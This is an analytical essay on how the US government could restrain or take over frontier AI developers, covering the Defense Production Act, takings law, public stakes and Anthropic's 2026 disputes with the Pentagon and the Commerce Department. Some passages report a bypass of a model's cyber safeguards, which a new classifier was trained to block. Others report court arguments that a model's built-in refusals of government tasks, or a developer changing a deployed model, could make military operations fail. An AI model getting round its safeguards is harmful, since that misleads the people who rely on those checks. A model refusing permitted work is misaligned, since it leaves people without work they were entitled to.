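Cheng and Katzke use three hypothetical scenarios to show how the government might combine these levers. When foreign rivals lure away American researchers with huge salaries, the government restricts researchers' travel and posts officials in the companies. After a Chinese breakthrough in drone swarms, it adds security clearances, board seats and permits for advanced chips. It buys a company outright only in the third scenario, when a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. It pays shareholders the company's current value, and a startup is a much smaller purchase than OpenAI or Google would be.

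Past examples of US government ownership include the railway company Conrail in 1976, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and General Motors in 2009. In each of these cases, the government stepped in because private firms were bankrupt or close to it. The firms' owners had little left to defend and badly needed public money. A frontier developer that can still raise billions from investors is in a far better position to refuse government ownership, though that could change quickly if investors lost interest.

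"Nationalisation" is also a rather loose label. One commenter pointed out that most American industries are subject to inspections and have government contracts without anyone calling them nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits the milder levers badly.

### What the Defense Production Act clearly allows

Much of the president's power to direct private companies comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War.

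The mildest power the Defense Production Act gives the government is to demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An official who learned from such a report that a company was close to AGI would still need separate legal authority to stop it.

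The Act also allows voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies that share plans or jointly limit production normally risk breaking antitrust law, but a government-approved agreement under the Act gives them a defence. The president must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump used those words on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum to the defense secretary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That finding concerned munitions, but AI developers could in principle use such agreements to share security information, or perhaps to slow development together.

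Under the Defense Production Act, the government can issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of its other work. The government pays for what it receives, but wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts. If an AI company already sells access to a model, the government can very probably require it to serve the armed forces before its commercial customers.

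The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could matter more for AGI. Regulations under the Act let the government make a supplier reserve capacity for defence orders, or limit how much anyone may use for a particular purpose. A president could try to cap the chips available for training commercial models and give the rest to a government project.

The Act requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material. According to the Congressional Research Service, these are that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. An order to a single company may therefore not need these findings. Advanced chips might well meet both tests. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced,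 and a president who used it only to stop private AGI would have to explain which defence need the unused chips served.

### Could the government demand the weights, or a different model?

The Act is much less clear about what a company must do when the government wants something other than its normal product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week, according to Lawfare, so there was no ruling on this question. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that a company's obligations depend on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

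Officials might want the model a company sells to everyone, but without its usual restrictions on use. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. The company would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would reply that terms of sale are things like price and payment dates, and that a supplier should not be able to block a military use through its standard contract.

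A demand for a copy of the weights is harder to justify. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and most leading developers sell access to their best models but keep the weights. The government's best argument is probably that the weights are a material the company has and the country needs, since the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and some technical information.

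The law is least clear on whether the government could order a company to retrain a model. A model trained to stop refusing certain tasks is arguably a new product that the company would have to design as well as deliver. But companies routinely adapt their models for customers, so a court might see a modest adjustment as part of the service they already sell. An order to build an AGI that the company had decided not to build would be much further from anything it sells.

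### An Act about to expire

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. The stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended the deadline from 30 September. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act eventually, as it has at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. But it has let most of the Act's powers lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, for about ten months from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains, though they can arguably place new orders under existing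 ones. The section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also restrict the president's priority and allocation orders to dealing with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies freely and dozens are in force. A House committee approved the bill in April by 41 votes to none, but it still had no Senate counterpart in August.

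### Why a president cannot simply seize a company

The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman tried to seize property without using that power.

On 8 April 1952, with the country at war in Korea and a strike about to close most of its steel mills, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running. He relied on the general powers of the presidency because his lawyers thought the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

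Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when acting with Congress's authority and weakest when acting against its expressed or implied will. Where Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided not to.

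If a president seized an AI company today without a statute, the company would point out that Congress let the seizure power expire in 1953. That lapse is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than its refusal in Truman's case, which was recent at the time, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess presidents on national security. But an AI project would have to look more urgent than steel did in wartime, when the army needed it for shells and tanks.

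Some older laws still give the government seizure powers. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can take possession of a plant whose owner fails to fill certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Another statute allows similar seizures when the country is at war or war is imminent. Both require the government to pay for what it takes. Congress wrote them with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether they extend to a data centre or a file of model weights.

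The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days, and the court's ruling largely put them back where they had been. If the government took a developer's weights, it could easily copy them, study them and use them to train another model in that time. A judge could order officials to delete every copy, but they would still know what they had learned. Even a company that expected to win in court would therefore have to stop the seizure in the first few days.

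### What it would cost

Even when a statute authorizes the government to take property, it must pay for what it takes. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts normally set at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. After the army took over a commercial laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for buildings and machines. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can also be property, so an AI company could claim for its trade secrets and lost customers in addition to its computers.

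OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). On that figure, the government would pay roughly:

- $43 billion for 5% of the company,
- $435 billion for a 51% majority,
- $852 billion for all of it.

Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all activities under the Defense Production Act since the 2020 fiscal year. Buying OpenAI would cost about 65 times as much. The United States could afford it, since it spends a similar amount on defence each year, but a president would need Congress to provide the money.

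A court would not simply adopt the March valuation. Investors in a funding round buy a small part of a company, often with special rights, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate what the whole company is worth. OpenAI's value may also have changed since then. Courts generally ignore a fall in price caused by the planned taking, so officials could not lower the compensation they owed by threatening OpenAI.

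The government might owe far less compensation if it only copied the weights for military use and let the company keep selling to everyone else. The company's loss might then be closer to a licence fee. Under the Constitution, forbidding private AGI is much cheaper than buying it. The government might owe nothing for a ban on training, because courts seldom treat a rule as a taking merely because it makes a business less valuable.

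A ban might instead run into the First Amendment. A ban on publishing research would be especially hard to defend after the encryption cases of the 1990s, though those cases do not settle whether model weights count as speech. A company ordered to retrain a model could argue that choosing how the model answers is an editorial decision, as the Supreme Court said in 2024 of social media companies arranging users' feeds. The government would answer that it was buying a tool for its own use and had no interest in what the company told anyone else. First Amendment arguments would not help much against a limit on chips or electricity, because such a limit applies regardless of what the machines compute.

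### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

If a company agrees to hand over shares, most of these constitutional problems disappear. The Trump administration had already acquired a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions.

Next, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and senior administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer describes both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 10 June 2026 Trump said he would invite the industry's top "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back, and that the public would become "very rich". In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5%. Shared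 equally among Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 each.

Later that month, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) still described the offer as only a reported discussion. The proposals differed greatly in what they would let the government do. At OpenAI's March valuation, the 50% stake Sanders proposed would be worth $426 billion and might give the government control, depending on its voting rights. A 5% stake would bring in money but very little influence. A golden share might cost almost nothing and still let officials veto the release of a model.

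Kalash favours small stakes with few or no votes, held by a separate public fund rather than by the ministry that regulates or buys AI. Companies might welcome this as protection against a punitive law or a forced break-up, either of which could cost them more than a little equity. Kalash worries most that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. It might hesitate to investigate a firm it partly owned, or feel obliged to rescue one that failed.

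The same conflict affects whether governments would block AGI. If the government held 5% of OpenAI, the public would lose money if officials halted the company's most valuable project and gain if it succeeded. That money matters much less than national security, but it still gives the government a reason to let OpenAI finish. A passive stake also gives the government no new power to stop the company.

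Techdirt describes the offer more harshly, as a cut that companies pay so that the president will leave them alone. If that is right, a company might have grounds to claim that it did not freely consent. But it would probably not sue, because it would still need the government's goodwill afterward, which is also why nuclear firms signed the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts.

### The argument over full ownership

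In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to a handful of oligarchs. Many readers thought this meant bailing the companies out. Ackerman replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing because the issue is who is sovereign, and named the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation.

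This doesn't work legally, because the Act hasn't given the government a general power to requisition property since 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes under any statute. Ackerman's political argument doesn't depend on the Act, though. If a company can build something that might kill everyone, as some of its own researchers believe, it is strange to let the company decide whether to build it. Ackerman isn't sure the companies can, and suggests they may be building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. Public ownership is a much better answer to the extinction machine than to the fraud, since it would leave taxpayers owning a fraudulent company.

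Thierer, writing in June, rejects every version, from full ownership to small stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that people find out which ideas work through competition between firms, and that officials who part-owned the industry would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. The proposed alternative is to deal with the risks and the wealth through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This is persuasive against public stakes meant to spread AI's profits, because taxes can do that without putting officials in charge. Someone who expects AGI to decide the balance of power between states will find it less persuasive, and might accept slower innovation in exchange for government control.

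David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had served as Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that AI companies invite nationalisation when they compare their products to nuclear weapons. Ackerman's column supports his point, since it uses the industry's most frightening statements to argue for nationalisation. But a company that believes the comparison would be hiding something important if it stopped making it. Officials already struggle to tell which projects are close to AGI, and they would find it harder if developers learned that being candid leads to nationalisation.

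## What the US government did to Anthropic in 2026

The US government used its powers against a frontier AI developer twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a security risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. The March dispute was over who decides what a model can be used for, and the June dispute was over whether Anthropic could release its models. Neither was about AGI, but together they are the best available evidence of how Washington behaves when it wants to restrain a private developer.

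### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and launch the strike. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

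That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

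Anthropic's case was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it preferred. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

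Both positions are reasonable up to a point. Suppliers often refuse to sell a product for uses they think it is unfit for, and people don't usually call that a veto. But if AI becomes central to how a country fights, a supplier's terms of use begin to work like policy, even though voters did not choose the supplier. People who expect states to take AGI out of private hands have this problem in mind.

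Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. As Lin pointed out, together these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. They make more sense as bargaining than as an assessment of risk.

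Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

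Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. That weekend its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about nationalisation on the social network X. He said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current course. The week's events supported his forecast, because the Pentagon had no need to own a developer while a competitor was willing to supply it. If only one company had an AGI, its refusal would harm the government far more, and officials would have a much stronger reason to force the company to comply.

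### What the designation did

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

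The government later dropped part of this reasoning. Anthropic gave evidence that after it supplies a model for military systems, it cannot read users' prompts, change the model or turn it off. Officials did not rebut this evidence. The Pentagon's lawyers then said the real danger was a tampered update. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

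The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov. A military with a working copy of a model on its own systems already has most of the practical control over it, whoever owns the company. The developer's remaining influence comes from the behavior it trained into the model and its ability to withhold the next version.

The announcements quickly hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred corporate customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

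### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
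| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Reason for the government's action | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing before acting. Lin also found that the designation fell outside Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read the section as aimed at hidden attacks, and saw no reason to think that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is planning one. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's boycott.

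Lin rejected Anthropic's further claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Anthropic had relied partly on the steel seizure case of 1952, but Lin found that it had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another supplier. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it remained focused on working productively with the government.

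The Washington court was more deferential from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April the judges declined to pause the designation, even though they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during an active conflict.

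Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that too. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

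The two courts weighed similar incidents very differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. In Lin's account, the overseas dispute consisted of one unnamed Anthropic executive questioning a use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

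The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function, and this wording can more easily include a supplier whose product refuses some tasks. The rest of the difference comes from how much each court trusted the Pentagon's judgement about security.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but not punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. They also block Trump's ban across the rest of the government. Even the ruling that Anthropic lost gives the state only a customer's power to stop buying, plus the power to tell its suppliers what to use. It doesn't let the Pentagon compel a company to do anything, and the dropped threat to use the Defense Production Act never came before either court.

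The Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

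Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. In April the company briefed officials on its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Amodei also held talks at the White House that month about working together. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The agencies were also not acting as a single government, since one was trying to expel Anthropic while others were asking for its best model.

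### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. By 12:25 the next morning, Kahn (2026) had reported in *Fortune* that both models were off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed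 Commerce had sent the letter.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet connection can suggest which country a user is in, but not their nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

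The two sides agreed that someone had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but they gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Anthropic later said the bypass was found by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in the company and supplies much of its computing power. David Sacks gave the government's account, which is reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that the bypass was serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work, that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

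Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tried, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, matched the most serious result.

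An interested party ran these tests, but the government seems to have offered no comparable evidence in public. If the results are right, the order kept Americans from using Fable while anyone in the world could download a model with the ability that had caused the alarm. Officials may still have worried that the same method would unlock a more dangerous ability.

### How access came back

On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Partners outside that first group had to wait longer for Mythos while Anthropic and the government worked out wider access.

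Officials withdrew the licence requirement once Anthropic promised several security measures, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Bove (2026), said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Part of the settlement was technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic said that it blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless programming requests. The company also made four broader commitments:

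- to give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

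The first of these commitments was not entirely new. The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic had worked with officials on such tests for nearly two years. The commitments gave Washington no shares, board seat or formal veto. But Anthropic made them while its best products were switched off, so they were hardly a free choice. Both sides will remember what happened in June the next time an official asks the company to delay a release. This is close to what Cheng and Katzke meant by soft nationalisation.

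### Was using Fable an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Administration Regulations. It normally changes the list of controlled items by issuing a public rule, often after a comment period. It can act much faster by sending a specific company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

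If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, export regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An order under export law could therefore apply to a foreign engineer's work at Anthropic's own offices. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

It is hard to say what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a request and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control, and its legal case is much stronger for some than for others.

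The weights are the easiest to bring under the law, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But the weights stay on the servers and ordinary users never receive them, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. It might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The government could instead claim that it is controlling dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are controlled, so an answer that explained how to build one might count as technology. However, the letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to make.

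The broadest claim is that any use of the running model is an export. It is the only claim that would justify cutting off every foreign customer, and it is also the weakest. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code.

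The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a competitor asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access would then amount to handing over some of the model's abilities, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a release.

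Other weaknesses in the letter became visible when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That seems a better fit, but it doesn't settle what counts as an export.

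The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument is less convincing because it is hard to reconcile with the main one. If users never receive the model, Anthropic arguably hasn't disseminated it.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The rule would have given the Commerce Department a firmer basis for controlling the weights in 2026, though not necessarily for controlling remote use of the models.

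In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use. The department's past practice supports that reading, although legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to confirm what the law already says.

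On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington over the order. It argued that remote use is not a release, and that Fable and its answers may be "informational materials", which a separate law protects from some trade restrictions. Officials lifted the order a week later, so anyone still suing had much less to gain from a ruling.

If the government used these powers against a company that kept its AGI for internal use, the weakest legal claim would not apply, because the company would have no foreign customers. The strongest claim, over the weights, would still apply to its foreign staff. Losing them could slow the project badly, but export law would not stop the company's American employees from continuing the work.

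### What the government stopped, and what it left alone

The June order shows that the US government can end the release of a frontier model in an evening, even on doubtful legal grounds. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it. A company that defies an export order risks penalties, and Anthropic also wanted the government's approval to reopen access. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, the government's letter three days later would have had very little effect.

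The order did not stop research or training. During the shutdown Anthropic trained the classifier that helped to end it. Anthropic's *Newsroom* announced a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, alongside Fable's return. Two updates to Fable followed within months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the second as available to individual subscribers and businesses, and it led Raschka's December comparison. Under such an order, a company that wanted to build AGI and use it privately would have lost three weeks of sales from its best models, and its foreign staff would have temporarily lost access to those models.

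The government never tried to stop training, so this isn't evidence that it couldn't. Both disputes began over what people might do with a finished model. We can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about whether Washington is willing to use force against a developer, but very little about whether it would recognise an AGI project in time.

The explanation for the quick reversal depends on whose account of June is right. If Sacks is right, the government wanted a flaw fixed and had no reason to keep the order once that was done. If Anthropic is right, officials overreacted and then retreated. Rozenshtein also thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle. Similar commercial pressure took more than twenty years to loosen controls on encryption, but frontier AI already had customers when the order arrived.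 Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

It is also unclear how far either case would apply to other companies. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Lin found that the March measures were meant to make a public example of the company, although the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. If the government's quarrel was mainly with Anthropic, it might have approached a developer on better terms with the administration informally instead of issuing an order.

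The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what Claude would do, while the Commerce Department wanted more. Neither department tried to take frontier AI away from private companies. Officials wanted to use the technology and keep adversaries from using it, and they were content to let companies keep building it as long as the companies cooperated.

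## Government and corporate programmes that could replace a blocked project

The government's disputes with Anthropic left frontier AI in private hands. If officials went further and stopped a company from building AGI, a government (at home or abroad) or another company might finish it instead. A government can raise more money than any company and can change the law, but no government has yet built a leading model, while a rival company may be only weeks behind the one that was stopped.

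### From an aside in 2015 to an official recommendation

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, written in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman urged every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Under his proposal, companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do but could keep their methods secret. He added in parentheses that governments, once they got serious, were "likely to out-resource any private company". He gave no figures, and he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for reading drafts, so two of the people with most to lose from a government project knew of the idea before either of their companies existed.

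Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected scientists, executives and officials to agree first that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, would then push the government to act. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

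Aschenbrenner thought the companies would probably merge their efforts "voluntarily", or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. The Pentagon would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On this forecast, a government project would absorb the private ones and keep most of their people. He allowed that the army might employ the researchers instead, but didn't expect it to.

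Aschenbrenner's main evidence that governments can move this fast is the pandemic. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of national income. This shows how quickly Congress can spend money in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a government can assemble a research organisation, which takes more than sending out payments. In Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb, the government started slowly. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting, and Szilard thought official sluggishness had cost the project at least a year.

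The forecast could still come true. Models that can build cyberattacks have already alarmed officials, as Aschenbrenner expected, but the government responded in June 2026 by restricting a release and then negotiating, without asking the companies to merge.

In its first recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the commission to study the security effects of trade with China, and it can only advise. All 12 members approved the report.

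The proposed programme would have paid companies to do much of the work. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. These measures would strengthen companies that cooperated and might leave others short of chips.

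### What the Energy Department has built so far

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the US government has to such a programme. The Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

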